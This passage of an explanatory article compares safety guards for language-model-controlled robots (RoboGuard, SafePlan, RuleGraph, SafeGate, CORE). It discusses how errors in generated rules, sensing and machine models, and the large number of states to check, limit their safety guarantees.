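| RoboGuard | 9 of 97 | 16 of 97 |
| SafePlan | 5 of 97 | 19 of 97 |
| RuleGraph | 0 of 97 | 81 of 97 |

In the last column, a faulty or incomplete plan counts as a failure, as does a wrong block. The column also favours RuleGraph, the only one of the three designed to complete part of an instruction. Given 40 entirely safe instructions, RuleGraph completed them all. Taheri and colleagues ran all these tests on simulated plans, without a physical robot.

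RuleGraph's rules depend on the robot's physical state. For example, one rule forbids the robot from touching a person while it is holding a knife, whereas a blocklist might forbid it from ever touching people. The system also drops any rule that would make a legitimate part of the instruction impossible.

In one of RoboGuard's errors, an instruction asked the robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven on with its door open, which is a fire hazard. RoboGuard's language model wrote a rule that forbade the recovery action, switching the oven off, and the checking program then approved the whole plan. In another case, the model forbade switching off a carbon monoxide detector but not unplugging it, which has the same effect. The checking program enforces whatever rule it receives, so its mathematical guarantee does not cover mistakes in the rule.

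*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) introduces SafeGate, which accepts, defers or rejects a request, then checks each step of an accepted plan. Its tests included 30 simulated scenarios and a physical robot. Other systems apply the idea of a safe set more directly. According to the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), they compute the states that a language model's proposed action could lead to and reject the action if any of those states is unsafe.

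### Sensing errors, wrong models and too many states

All these methods depend on the state the software infers from its sensors, and that inference can be wrong, as it was in the Cruise collision. Engineers can allow for known errors by adding a margin. If the warehouse robot's distance reading may be 0.3 metres too long, the robot has to treat a reading of 2.5 metres as 2.2 and slow to about 1.48 m/s. If it also takes half a second to react, the limit falls to about 1.25 m/s. Wider margins block more actions that would have been safe, which is a particular problem in recovery states.

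CORE's failures came from errors in sensing and interpretation. In some simulated runs, the image model recognised a hazard only after the robot had entered it. In others, depth measurement errors produced false obstacles that blocked safe tasks. On the real robot, most failures occurred because the software misidentified objects or got their locations wrong. In a separate test, the image model took about 4.1 seconds per answer, during which the warehouse robot would travel 8 metres.

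CORE's barrier function also requires that a new reading never reclassify the robot's current position as unsafe. The researchers estimate how often sensing will violate this condition and calculate that at least 90% of trips will be safe if their error estimates are right. A person who steps directly in front of the robot can violate the condition no matter how good the rules are.

The model of the machine may also be wrong. If a worn brake slows the warehouse robot at 0.4 m/s² instead of 0.5, the robot needs more than 3 metres to stop from 1.58 m/s and hits an obstacle that the calculation had treated as avoidable. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues guarantee safety only while the surroundings behave as the model allows. They acknowledge that the need for such a model is their method's main downside, but argue that it is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the state.

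CORE uses a simple model in which the robot directly sets its own speed and can therefore always stop. This may be adequate for a slow robot indoors, but it leaves out the stopping distance that made the ban on hard braking dangerous. Ravichandran and colleagues note that high-speed driving would need a more detailed model.

There can also be too many states for a program to check. Ramadge and Wonham point out that the number of states may grow exponentially with the number of components. Ten independent machines with three states each have 59,049 combined states, and 20 have about 3.5 billion. A program that divides a robot's two position coordinates, heading and speed into 100 steps each has 100 million states to check. Adding one person's position and velocity, which takes four more numbers divided the same way, raises the total to 10 quadrillion.

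Engineers can reduce the number by leaving out details that don't affect safety. The model of the water tank, for example, does not need to include the heater's energy use. They can also use a backup manoeuvre, which requires checking only one course of action from the current state. But this can make the safe set too small. If the backup is braking, a robot would have to slow down for an obstacle even when it could swerve around it.
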